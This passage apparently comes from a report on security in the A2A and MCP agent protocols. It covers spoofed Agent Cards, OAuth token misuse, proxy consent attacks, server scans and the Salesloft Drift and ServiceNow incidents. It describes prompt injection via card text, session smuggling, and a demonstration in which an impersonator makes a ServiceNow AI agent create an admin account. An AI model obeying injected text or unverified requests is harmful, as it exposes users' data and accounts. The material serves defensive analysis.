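The protocol's opaque execution becomes a problem when the remote agent delegates part of the work. Suppose the agency's agent passes Dana's hotel booking to a hotel broker's agent. The agency's agent is now the client. It reads the broker's card, logs in with the agency's credential and receives a new task with an identifier from the broker's server. The standard fields of Dana's original task don't name the broker or link the two tasks. Her assistant receives the same "working" status whether the agency is using its own booking system or has involved three other companies.

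The firm may therefore not know who has received Dana's name and travel dates. It learns of the broker only if the agency's agent mentions it, perhaps because the broker has asked for a permission that the agency cannot give. Even then, the firm has only the agency's account of the request.

Opaque execution also limits the effect of the duty in section 13.1. The broker's server checks the agency's boundaries, because the agency is its caller, but it cannot apply the firm's. A2A's traceability extension can help operators join their records, but only if they all take part. A firm that needs to approve subcontractors would have to write that requirement into its contract with the agency.

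### False and misleading cards

An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address for requests. Ghumare, citing the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this shadowing. A client that accepts the copy sends its tasks to the attacker, possibly with a credential that works at the real agency. AG2 notes that someone who tampers with a card can also remove a login requirement or advertise capabilities that the real agent lacks. The firm can detect such changes by checking the card's signature against a key it already associates with the agency.

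A lookalike agency can register a similar name and publish its own card with a valid signature, so the firm has to rely on a list of agencies its staff have approved. Registries could help, but Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard one, so each organisation has to build or buy its own.

Honest publishers also have a reason to exaggerate. An assistant often chooses between agents by reading the skills listed on their cards, and Ghumare tells developers that the example requests on a card are closer to product copy than to documentation. An agent that claims to handle every kind of travel may be chosen over one that describes its limits accurately. A2A does not test whether an agent has the skills on its card. If the agency signed the card, the firm can at least show later who made the claim.

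Card text can also carry prompt injection into the client's model, for example to make it prefer that agent. A signature doesn't prevent this when the publisher wrote the text, and Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input. The specification requires implementations to clean user-provided content to prevent injection, but doesn't explain how. A client can limit the damage by having ordinary code handle addresses and credentials, and by showing its model only the cards of approved agents. Misleading text could then still affect which agent the model picks, but not where the firm's credentials go. Malicious instructions can also arrive later, in the messages of a running task, as in the attack called session smuggling.

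Clients keep copies of an Agent Card to avoid downloading it for every request. The publisher can state how long a copy should last, and if it doesn't, each client may set its own limit. An agency that discovers a false address on its card can replace the file immediately, but some clients may go on using the old one.

There is much less evidence about how often these attacks would succeed. Anbiaee and colleagues compared the risks of A2A, MCP and two other protocols in February 2026, shortly before version 1.0 of A2A froze. They collected threats from earlier research, identified twelve risks and rated the likelihood and impact of each when operators create, run and update a system. The ratings for A2A are expert judgements. The study's only experiment measured how often an MCP client connected to several servers ran a tool from the wrong provider.

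The MCP experiment resembles the copied card because in both cases a client mistakes one provider for another. But an A2A client can fetch a card from a known domain and check its signature, so the MCP error rates cannot be applied to A2A. Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that A2A's security still needs empirical validation. They report that Habler and colleagues (2025) applied the MAESTRO threat-modelling method to A2A and stressed weaknesses in card management, task integrity and authentication. They also describe proposals by Louck and colleagues (2025) for protecting sensitive data as largely conceptual.

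Anbiaee and colleagues also describe A2A as using OAuth 2.0 for mutual authentication between agents. Version 1.0 permits this but lets the server choose a plain API key instead, which identifies the client but not the server. The client then has to rely on the server's TLS certificate, which the specification recommends but does not require the client to check.

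## Access tokens in the Model Context Protocol

A2A lets each agent's publisher choose a login method. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has one main method, OAuth, and specifies it in more detail, including which server a client may use a token with. OAuth lets a program act on a person's account at another service without learning the person's password. The *Authorization* (2026) section of the MCP specification makes authorization optional, so an operator may run a server with no login. Operators who want a login on a server that clients reach over the web should follow the OAuth procedure. Servers on the user's own computer take their credentials from that computer.

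### How a client gets a token

Suppose Dana's assistant uses another company's itinerary service to enter flights and hotel stays in her online calendar, which a separate provider hosts. The itinerary service is an MCP server. OAuth gives each party to the login a role. Dana is the resource owner, whose permission the assistant needs. The assistant is the client, and the itinerary service is the resource server. An authorization server logs Dana in, asks for her consent and issues tokens. The itinerary company may run the authorization server itself or use another company's.

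1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The itinerary server refuses it and replies with the address of a file about its login, often with the scopes the assistant will need.
2. The file names the authorization server. The assistant looks up how that server works and identifies itself with a client ID.
3. The assistant opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. The request includes the scopes, the itinerary server's address and a return address for the reply.
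4. Dana logs in and consents. The authorization server sends her browser to the return address with an authorization code.
5. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every request it sends to the itinerary server.

Someone who intercepts the code in step 4 could try to redeem it first. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents this by requiring a secret to redeem the code. The assistant generates the secret before step 3, sends only a value derived from it in step 3, and sends the secret itself in step 5.

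A client can get its ID in three ways. The two companies can arrange one in advance. With dynamic client registration, any program can register itself immediately by submitting a name and a return address. In the newest method, the client's ID is the web address of a file that describes the client.

If the assistant later tries something its token does not cover, the server should name the missing scope, and the assistant can request a new token. This is more precise than A2A's paused task, which does not define what an approval grants. But a scope such as "files:write" covers writing in general, not a particular file. The new token should keep the earlier scopes, so a client's permissions tend to grow as it works.

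The travel agency's agent would probably skip Dana's consent step at the airline, because OAuth also lets a client obtain a token for its own account. That token would identify only the agency. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a protocol for recording delegation, points out that MCP's use of OAuth authenticates the last hop but keeps no record of the delegations before it.

### Tying a token to one server

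A token's audience is the server it is meant for. MCP uses bearer tokens, so without an audience check, a dishonest server could take the token it received from Dana's assistant and use it at another service. RFC 8707, an internet standard from 2020, addresses this with a field where the client names the server it wants the token for. MCP clients must include the field in steps 3 and 5, and an MCP server must reject any token not issued specifically for it. An attacker who broke into the itinerary server could still use Dana's token there, but the calendar provider would refuse it.

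The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the field ties a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the field anyway, in the hope that more servers will support it. If the authorization server ignores the field, the operator of an MCP server needs another way to confirm that the token is for its server. Skipping the check would be easier, and the client would not notice.

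### Token passthrough

The itinerary server needs the calendar provider's permission to change Dana's calendar. As a shortcut, an engineer might have the assistant obtain a token issued by the calendar provider and send it to the itinerary server. The itinerary server then accepts the token without checking its audience and forwards it unchanged to the provider, which recognises its own token and makes the change. The MCP specification calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

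The itinerary server wrongly treats any valid token as permission to use the server. The calendar provider may assume that the itinerary server checked the token before passing it on, or that the request came directly from the party it issued the token to. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a thief with a stolen calendar token can use the itinerary server as a relay, and that clients can get around limits that depend on a token's audience. It adds that the provider's logs may show the request under the wrong identity, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

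MCP requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it and never to forward them. When the itinerary server needs the calendar, it acts as an OAuth client and gets a separate token from the calendar provider's authorization server. The provider then knows that the itinerary service is calling. Only the itinerary server's records link the two tokens. Proposals for exchanging tokens across organisations are meant to close this gap.

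### A proxy that reuses an earlier consent

A server that follows this rule can still fail in another way. The itinerary server acts as a proxy, passing requests from many clients to the calendar provider. It may use one client ID for all of them, since the provider may not let each client register. The provider then treats Dana's assistant and every other program behind the proxy as the same client.

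When Dana first connects her assistant, the provider asks whether the itinerary server may edit her calendar. She agrees, and the provider stores a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. Later, an attacker registers a program with the itinerary server, giving a return address they control, and persuades Dana to open a link that starts a login for that program. The provider skips the consent page because the cookie is present and the client ID is the one Dana approved earlier. The itinerary server then sends its authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token that gives access to Dana's calendar through the itinerary server.

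This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the proxy in place of the compiler. Dana consented only to her own assistant's use of the itinerary service, but the itinerary server treats her consent as covering any program that connects. The calendar provider cannot detect this because the itinerary server uses the same client ID for every program. An audience check does not help because the attacker's token is for the itinerary server. PKCE does not help because the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

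The specification requires such a proxy to obtain the user's consent for each newly registered client before it contacts the further service. The proxy must remember which clients each user has approved, and it must reject any return address that does not exactly match the registered one. Its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. If the itinerary server followed these rules, Dana would see a consent page for a program she had never heard of, but she would still have to read it, and the attacker would have chosen the program's name.

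### What the July 2026 version changed

The MCP version of 28 July 2026 kept these rules and changed several related parts of the protocol. The largest change made requests stateless. Previously, a client opened a session with a handshake and attached the session's ID to later requests. Now each request carries the protocol version and the client's details, in a field that can also hold trace identifiers. The maintainers' announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), presents this mainly as a way to let any copy of a server answer any request.

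Removing the session ID also prevents anyone from stealing one to take over another user's session. But a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, such as a trip number, which the model passes back as ordinary input. This brings back the earlier problem of another customer's booking reference because, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, sending a handle is not evidence that an agent is allowed to use it. Servers must not accept a handle as a login, and should tie each handle to the user named in a verified token. The maintainers also removed the command that listed a client's long-running tasks because, according to the Model Context Protocol release-candidate notes, they could not limit the list safely without sessions. A2A kept its equivalent command and requires the server to filter the list for each caller.

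A second change addresses mix-up attacks. An assistant may deal with dozens of MCP servers and their authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of these can trick the assistant into sending them an authorization code that an honest authorization server issued. PKCE does not stop this, because the assistant sends its secret along with the code. The assistant must now record which authorization server it expects a reply from, and compare this with the issuer named in the reply before it redeems the code. However, authorization servers are only advised to name themselves. The assistant must reject a reply without a name if the server has announced that it always includes one. Otherwise, it proceeds. A fuller draft of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that the check gives no protection when an honest server leaves out its name. The maintainers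 expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

The new version also binds a client's credentials (the ID and any secret it received on registering) to the authorization server that issued them. According to the Model Context Protocol change list, clients must store these credentials under the issuer's name, never present them to a different issuer, and register again if an MCP server switches to another. This prevents a client from accidentally giving one company's credentials to another. But the MCP server names its own authorization server, so a client that follows these rules will still register with a dishonest authorization server if a dishonest MCP server names one.

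The fourth change governs who can receive stored copies of what a server offers. A company may route its employees' MCP traffic through a gateway that stores tool lists to avoid fetching them repeatedly. If the itinerary server shows extra tools to managers, the gateway could show a manager's list to everyone. Servers must now label each list with a cacheScope field. "Public" means the gateway may give the copy to any user, and "private" means it may reuse the copy only for the same authorization, so a different access token needs its own copy.

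A server can apply the wrong caching label to a result. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) warns that other users may receive a result labelled "public" even if it came from a server that requires a login, and that servers must not rely on the label alone to control access. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a guide to the official Python software, says that results are private by default and expire immediately, but it lets the client decide whether to honour the label.

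The maintainers also deprecated dynamic client registration, which the proxy attack relies on, in favour of client IDs that point to a published file. The older method still works while operators switch. The newer method is vulnerable when an application runs on the user's computer, because a malicious program there can give the address of a genuine application's file, and the consent page then shows the genuine application's name.

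### What scans of exposed servers found

The best-known measurement comes from Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, written for the security company Knostic. In 2025, Knostic searched Shodan, an index of machines connected to the internet, for signs of MCP and found 1,862 servers. It checked 119 by hand and got a list of tools from all of them without logging in. Later writers have overstated this result. Prakash, for example, reports that a scan of about 2,000 servers found none with authentication, but Knostic checked only 119. Its method also looked for servers that answered without a login, so it would have missed many that required one.

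Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used a sounder method. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from Shodan and a similar index, FOFA, and sent each an MCP handshake. They kept the 7,973 that replied correctly, including servers that required a login. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server. Of all 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The May 2026 study predates the July version of the protocol and covers only servers that the two indexes could reach.

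The researchers looked at some of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. One was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes open servers that use stored credentials to connect to other systems. A stranger who connects to one of these servers can use its credentials without seeing them.

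Zhou and colleagues then tested the OAuth logins of 119 servers (the same number as Knostic's, by coincidence) and found at least one fault in each. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone's data.

| What the server did wrong | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Let anyone register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Accepted logins without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
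| Did not show the return address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepted a return address other than the registered one | 28 |
| Accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 |
| Used PKCE with the client but not with the further service | 12 |
| Accepted altered routing data on the way back from the further service | 7 |
| Accepted the same authorization code twice | 6 |
| Left out, or made predictable, the value that links a reply to its request | 3 |

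These counts add up to 335, although the paper reports 325 faults in total, so small differences between the counts mean little. The sample is also unrepresentative, because the researchers could test only servers that offered dynamic client registration, and they excluded 316 that had strict company access controls. The finding that 114 servers registered anyone therefore probably overstates the rate among OAuth servers as a whole.

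The newest figures come from *Exposed by Design* (August 2026), which tested 414 live servers and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all were open, but the tokens in the cases it reported were often predictable or empty. The share without OAuth in the May study was about 70%. The August study also found 687 tools, across 640 servers, that offered to run operating-system commands without a login.

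### Deployment errors or protocol flaws

Defenders of MCP can reply that these are operators' mistakes, since the specification already forbids passthrough and requires audience checks. Tabata (2026) similarly argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes apply long-established OAuth practice and introduce no new concepts. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier study of OAuth outside MCP, in which 97 of 100 login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Many of the faults in the table, such as accepting a code twice, are ordinary OAuth mistakes that would be faults under any protocol.

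An operator who publishes tools without a login still complies with MCP, because authorization is optional. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that operators generally meant these open servers to run locally or inside a trusted network, where leaving out a login is more reasonable. The 2024 version of MCP had no authentication requirements, and the OAuth rules were added in stages over the following year. Zhou and colleagues think many operators built just enough of the login to make connections work. Optional authorization makes that choice easy, and a client cannot tell from the protocol whether a server has no login because its tools are harmless or because its operator forgot to add one.

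Operators and the specification share responsibility for the flaws in dynamic registration. Operators should have restricted the return addresses they accepted, but the specification recommended the feature in March 2025, and it was the easiest way to connect clients to servers they had not used before. Seven of the nine officially catalogued vulnerabilities that Zhou and colleagues reported came from unrestricted registration. The maintainers' decision to deprecate dynamic registration suggests that they no longer think better implementation is enough.

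Even with perfect compliance, the airline could still cancel the wrong customer's flight at the agency's request, because the token's issuer, audience and scope would all be correct. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that the question at each tool call is whether the right principal authorized that particular action, whatever credential the agent holds. OAuth, as MCP uses it, does not establish this when an agent calls a tool under its own account.

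## The Salesloft Drift and ServiceNow incidents

A stolen token can also pass every check. In August 2025, an intruder used valid tokens to copy records from many companies' Salesforce systems, which hold details of customers, sales and support requests. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat service that companies put on their websites and connect to Salesforce. Drift is a product of Salesloft, a sales software company.

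### How the intruder got Drift's tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate, and published the findings on its *Trust Center* in September 2025. Mandiant found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, from March, five months before the thefts, until June. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers' connections to other services.

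CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or why the tokens were in the cloud environment. In its closing summary, Mandiant wrote that the intruder used Salesloft's own GitHub access tokens to look for stored secrets, but it did not explain where those tokens came from.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August. Drift's tokens let the intruder query and export user accounts, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. The intruder then searched the copies for credentials to other systems, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake.

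Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". The figure is for organizations that the theft may have exposed, not for confirmed losses. They include several that sell security, such as Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Google's own written account gives no total.

Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August, Google found that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

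### Why logins and second factors did not help

When a company connects a service such as Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logs in, with a second factor if the company requires one, and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues the service an access token and a refresh token. The service can use the refresh token to get new access tokens without the administrator. Requests made with these tokens don't require a password or second factor, so the intruder could use the tokens Drift held without logging in.

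The requests also looked normal. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's research, traffic from an approved integration sets off no sign-in alarms and blends in with ordinary automation. But Drift's own traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, and after the theft Salesloft told customers to treat any Drift connection from elsewhere as suspect. Some of the intruder's requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic starts. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked these requests, although an intruder inside Drift's cloud environment might have been able to send them from those addresses.

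*The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security company SpecterOps, argues that customers saw Drift as an approved Salesforce app when in practice they had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud. Salesloft kept secrets for its AWS environment in GitHub, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could reach AWS. The chain of trust ran from customers' Salesforce accounts to Drift, then to Salesloft's AWS environment and its GitHub account.

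| Who relied on whom | For what | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Customer on Drift | To use Salesforce records properly | The administrator, when approving the connection |
| Customer on Salesloft | To keep the tokens safe | Salesloft, out of the customer's sight |
| Drift's AWS environment on GitHub | To keep its secrets safe | Salesloft, which missed months of intrusion |
| Salesforce on whoever presented a token | To be Drift | **Nobody** |

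### How the companies cut off access

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Salesloft later replaced the keys it managed centrally for OAuth connections, which invalidated the affected tokens. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed strings that a customer creates at the other service, so it had to ask those customers to cancel their own keys.

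Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (February 2026) reported that Salesforce had reconnected Salesloft's other products but not Drift.

The revocation did not recover the stolen records. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew that the intruder appeared to have found more keys and tokens in them, each valid until the customer changed it. The delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026, five months after the revocation, and BleepingComputer found that the attackers had used data from the Drift thefts.

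### The flaw in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's software handles companies' internal requests, such as support tickets and hardware orders. On 23 October 2025, AppOmni told ServiceNow that a stranger who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee. ServiceNow fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) a week later, and it became public in January 2026.

Employees can use ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, from outside programs such as Slack. The chatbot then has to establish which program is calling and which employee is using it. A program can identify itself with a secret, and ServiceNow can link the employee to an account automatically. When ServiceNow added channels for outside AI agents, it combined two assumptions:

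- Anyone who presented the secret was an approved program. But ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer and never changed it, so a person who learned it from one installation could use it at any other where the channels were active.
- An approved program would name its user truthfully. The channels therefore linked the user to an account by email address alone, with no second factor.

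Either assumption alone would have done much less harm. The shared secret by itself let a stranger in only as an unidentified outsider. If each customer had had a separate secret, linking accounts by email would have meant trusting one known partner to identify its users. AppOmni says a second factor at the linking step would have stopped the attack, and suggests ServiceNow left it out to make the connection seamless.

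### How an AI agent widened the flaw

AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly small risk by itself. An attacker could message support staff in an executive's name and ask for a favour, but could not see the reply. The chatbot's ordinary functions follow fixed steps that a developer wrote, which limits what a caller can do.

AI agents have no such fixed steps. AppOmni found that the chatbot could start any active agent that the impersonated employee had permission to use, even if the company had never deployed that agent to a channel. ServiceNow gave customers an example agent that could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and roles. In its test, AppOmni impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new account with full administrative rights.

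The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted the answer from the same conversation, so the impersonator could approve the changes without seeing the question. A person's approval adds protection only if the system separately verifies who is approving.

| Who relied on whom | For what | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the calling program | To be an approved agent | ServiceNow, with a secret common to all customers |
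| Chatbot on the calling program | To name its real user | **Nobody** |
| AI agent on the chatbot | To pass on that user's wishes | The agent, by asking the impersonator |
| Database on the AI agent | To stay within the user's permissions | ServiceNow, correctly but for the wrong person |

ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the example agent. According to the ServiceNow advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, the company updated most of the installations it hosts on 30 October. Customers who run the software themselves had to install a new version. AppOmni warns that customers can still build equally powerful agents and connect them in the same way. It recommends requiring a second factor for account linking, reviewing agents before deployment, and switching off unused ones. AppOmni, which sells tools for this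 work, ranks the flaw as the most severe "AI-driven" one so far.

MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), includes ServiceNow's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and a 14 January assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which lists exploitation as "none". Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) also reported no known exploitation. Unlike the Drift thefts, the ServiceNow attack is therefore a demonstration, although an actual attacker's changes would have appeared under a real employee's name and been hard to spot.

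### Whether an interoperability standard would have helped

Drift already connected to Salesforce through a standard, OAuth. MCP adds a rule that servers must reject tokens issued for another server, but this would not have stopped the thefts, because the intruder used tokens issued for Salesforce to access Salesforce. Requiring Drift to sign each request with a private key, as King and colleagues propose for agents, would have stopped someone who had copied only the tokens. An intruder in Drift's cloud environment might have taken the key as well, unless Drift kept it in hardware that never releases it.

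Standard connections probably made it easier to steal from so many companies. Every customer's Salesforce system accepted the same kinds of query, and one of the intruder's programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". But OAuth limited the harm once someone noticed the theft, because two companies could cancel Drift's Salesforce tokens for all customers in a day, a protection that customers with API keys didn't have.

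Shapira (2026), in *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?*, argues that an OAuth connection gives a person a consent screen and security staff a token they can later inspect and revoke, while a chain of agents forms as it runs and provides neither. Shapira, a co-founder of the security company Reco, offers no incident data. The Drift case supports his point about revocation, but customers misjudged where their tokens would end up despite its consent screens. He also overstates the contrast, because an MCP server that uses OAuth issues a token that its operator can revoke.

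The ServiceNow incident directly involved agent-to-agent communication. ServiceNow had created the vulnerable channels to support it, and had also built an A2A interface that required a login. This interface converted incoming tasks into the chatbot's format and put them in the chatbot's queue. The chatbot's older interface led to the same queue but accepted the shared secret instead of a login, so an attacker could bypass the A2A login even if every A2A client followed the protocol.

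A2A's requirement to check authorization on every operation would not have prevented this, because ServiceNow did check permissions, but for the wrong person. A better standard might have helped, since A2A leaves each company to work out how an outside agent shows whom it is acting for. Requiring signed evidence of that person's identity, and requiring ServiceNow to check it on both routes, would have ruled out linking by email address. Without such a requirement, demand for agents that can connect to one another encouraged ServiceNow to open a new way in before it could reliably identify the people using it.

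### Access that lasts after the approval

AI services tend to hold long-lived access because they work when their users are absent. A sales chatbot has to update records at night, and an agent may need to finish a task after its user has gone home. A service that had to ask for consent each time would be much less useful, and users might approve the requests without reading them. But a thief can keep using self-renewing tokens until someone revokes them, and Drift kept such tokens for hundreds of companies in one place.

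The simplest remedy is to end access that nobody needs. The security company Sophos (2025) reported that its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Sophos itself used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, which greatly reduced its risk. It still had to ask its suppliers whether they were affected, and one had not yet replied.

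A breach in June 2026 also began with access that its owner no longer needed. Klue, a market intelligence service, connects to customers' sales systems and other tools. *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the findings of Huntress, a security company whose sales data the attackers stole. The attackers entered through a long-dormant credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype, then added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other services. Salesforce disconnected Klue's app after noticing unusual activity. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) names the security company Tanium among those affected. Tanium is also on Google's list of companies that the Drift thefts may have exposed.

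Klue could have blocked that entry by deleting an unused credential. Drift's tokens were in daily use, so expiring unused tokens would not have helped. Its customers would have needed narrower permissions, such as ones that excluded support cases, or limits on where requests could come from.

The companies behind an approved connection can also change. Since the breach, Salesloft has announced three more suppliers that handle data for Drift and its other services: Confluent Cloud Kafka from February 2026, Ada Chatbot from March and 1Mind from May. A customer who approved Drift in 2024 would learn of these suppliers from a notice and would not see a new consent screen.

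The closest 2026 parallel involved Context.ai and Vercel, which have both published reports on it. Context.ai offered an office product whose AI agents could work in a user's other applications. Its *Security Update* (2026) says that an intruder entered its AWS environment in March and probably took users' OAuth tokens. One token appears to have come from an employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. The employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings permitted.

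Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and eventually read customers' stored settings. Settings that customers had not marked as sensitive could include passwords and keys, so Vercel told the affected customers to replace them. Vercel describes these customers as a "limited subset" and gives no number. The intruder did not need to attack the agents' language models, and Vercel as a company had never bought the product.

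The unchecked link was the employee's consent, which exposed Vercel's systems without any decision by Vercel's security staff. Context.ai had detected the intrusion in March, told one customer and shut down the servers, but this could not cancel the tokens the intruder had already copied. Context.ai recognised the token theft only on 19 April, after Vercel shared information from its own investigation.

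## Trace context passed between agents

Companies that connect their systems often need each other's help to reconstruct an incident, as Context.ai needed Vercel's, because each company's records cover only part of the chain. Distributed tracing helps engineers join those records. The first system to handle a piece of work gives it an identifier, and later systems copy that identifier into their own records, so engineers can search for it to find every step.

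Suppose the agency charges Dana's firm for two seats to Lisbon. The firm's records contain one booking task, and the airline's contain two purchases among thousands of others from the agency. Engineers have to match these entries by time and passenger name if the records don't share an identifier. A shared identifier would let them run a single search, which might show that the agency's agent treated a resent request as a new one.

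Tracing software records each operation as a span, a record of what ran, when it started and finished, and which other span caused it. A trace is the set of spans that share an identifier. Each company stores the spans it records, and only a few identifiers, called the trace context, travel with the request. *Context propagation*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such records, describes how service A sends service B the identifiers of the trace and of A's own span. Service B then creates a new span in the same trace and records A's span as the parent.

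Tracing vendors used to pass these identifiers on in their own formats, which worked as long as one vendor monitored a whole application. *Trace Context* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, replaced those formats with a common one that has two parts, traceparent and tracestate.

### The traceparent header

When Dana's assistant sends its request to the agency, it attaches a line like this one:

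`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

Hyphens separate the four fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 00 | The version of the format |
| trace-id | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | The whole trace, here everything done for Dana's trip |
| parent-id | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | The sender's current span, here the assistant's request to the agency |
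| trace-flags | 01 | Eight on/off settings, of which version 00 defines one |

The values are hexadecimal, so each character stands for four bits. The trace-id has 32 characters, or 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. Two systems that each pick a trace-id at random will almost never pick the same one.

The only defined flag is called "sampled". Recording every request takes a lot of resources, so many systems record only a share of them, such as 1 in 100. The flag shows the next system that the sender may have recorded its part of the trace. Software has to check the last bit of the field rather than the whole number, because 01 and 09 both have that bit switched on.

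When the agency's agent calls the airline, it keeps the trace-id and replaces the parent-id with the identifier of its own span:

`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The airline files its own span under the agency's. Anyone with all three companies' records can then reconstruct the order of events, from the assistant to the agency to the airline.

### Tracestate and baggage

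The tracestate header holds extra data for tracing vendors. W3C illustrates it with two invented vendors, Congo and Rojo. A request from Congo's system arrives at Rojo's with the entry `congo=t61rcWkgMzE`. Rojo keeps this entry and adds its own to the left, so the leftmost entry shows which vendor's system last updated traceparent. A header can hold up to 32 entries, each with a value of up to 256 characters that only that vendor needs to understand.

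Baggage carries data for the applications themselves, as a list of names and values that developers choose, such as `channel=telegram,tenant=acme`. (A tenant is one customer of a service that keeps many customers' data apart.) A value that the first program adds can reach every later program without any change to the ones in between. W3C specifies baggage separately, in *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024). This was still a Candidate Recommendation, a stage short of a finished standard, when W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) set a mid-2026 target for completing it.

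### How A2A and MCP carry the identifiers

A2A agents that communicate over the web can send all three items as HTTP headers. A2A's core message has no trace fields, so publishers define this use through extensions, which an agent lists on its card. In the example for Aion's extension, a client asks an agent to summarise an invoice and attaches the traceparent value shown above for Dana's request, along with baggage that names a sender, a channel and a tenant. If a connection has no headers, the client can put the same values in the request's metadata.

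In Aion's extension, the client sends its identifiers, and the server is not supposed to return any. The agency could therefore link its records to Dana's, but her firm would have to ask the agency for anything recorded there. The extension takes effect whenever a request contains it, even if the client has not explicitly switched it on.

MCP servers on a user's own computer exchange messages with the client over a local channel that has no HTTP headers, so MCP puts the identifiers inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. MCP's own names in that field normally start with a prefix. *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (Cole, 2025) proposed an exception for traceparent, tracestate and baggage, because existing software already used the plain names. If only some developers had added a prefix, their traces would no longer have connected with the others. Cole proposed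 the same convention for the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents.

The proposal, SEP-414, became part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in the version of 28 July 2026, whose change list files it under minor changes. Its two-sentence security section notes that trace context may include identifiers that link records and tells developers to "follow existing data-handling guidance appropriate to their environment", but does not mention forged values.

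Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that a neighbouring field, the client's name and version, is self-reported and that servers should not rely on it for security decisions. The three trace names have no such warning, although a general rule tells developers not to make assumptions about the values of any reserved name.

Official MCP software does little checking. The Ruby SDK passes on the three values unchanged, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Model Context Protocol's *MCP PHP SDK* documents a function that accepts even malformed values. If a request has a traceparent in both its HTTP headers and `_meta`, the PHP function uses the one in `_meta`. An operator whose gateway deletes the trace headers of incoming requests may wrongly think the outside trace context is gone, because the copy in `_meta` still reaches the server.

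Another proposal, SEP-2028, would copy `_meta` values into HTTP headers so that gateways and monitoring tools could follow a trace without reading the message body. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* describes the same problem with MCP method and tool names. Before MCP put those names in headers, a gateway had to hold each request and parse its body, which simpler equipment cannot do.

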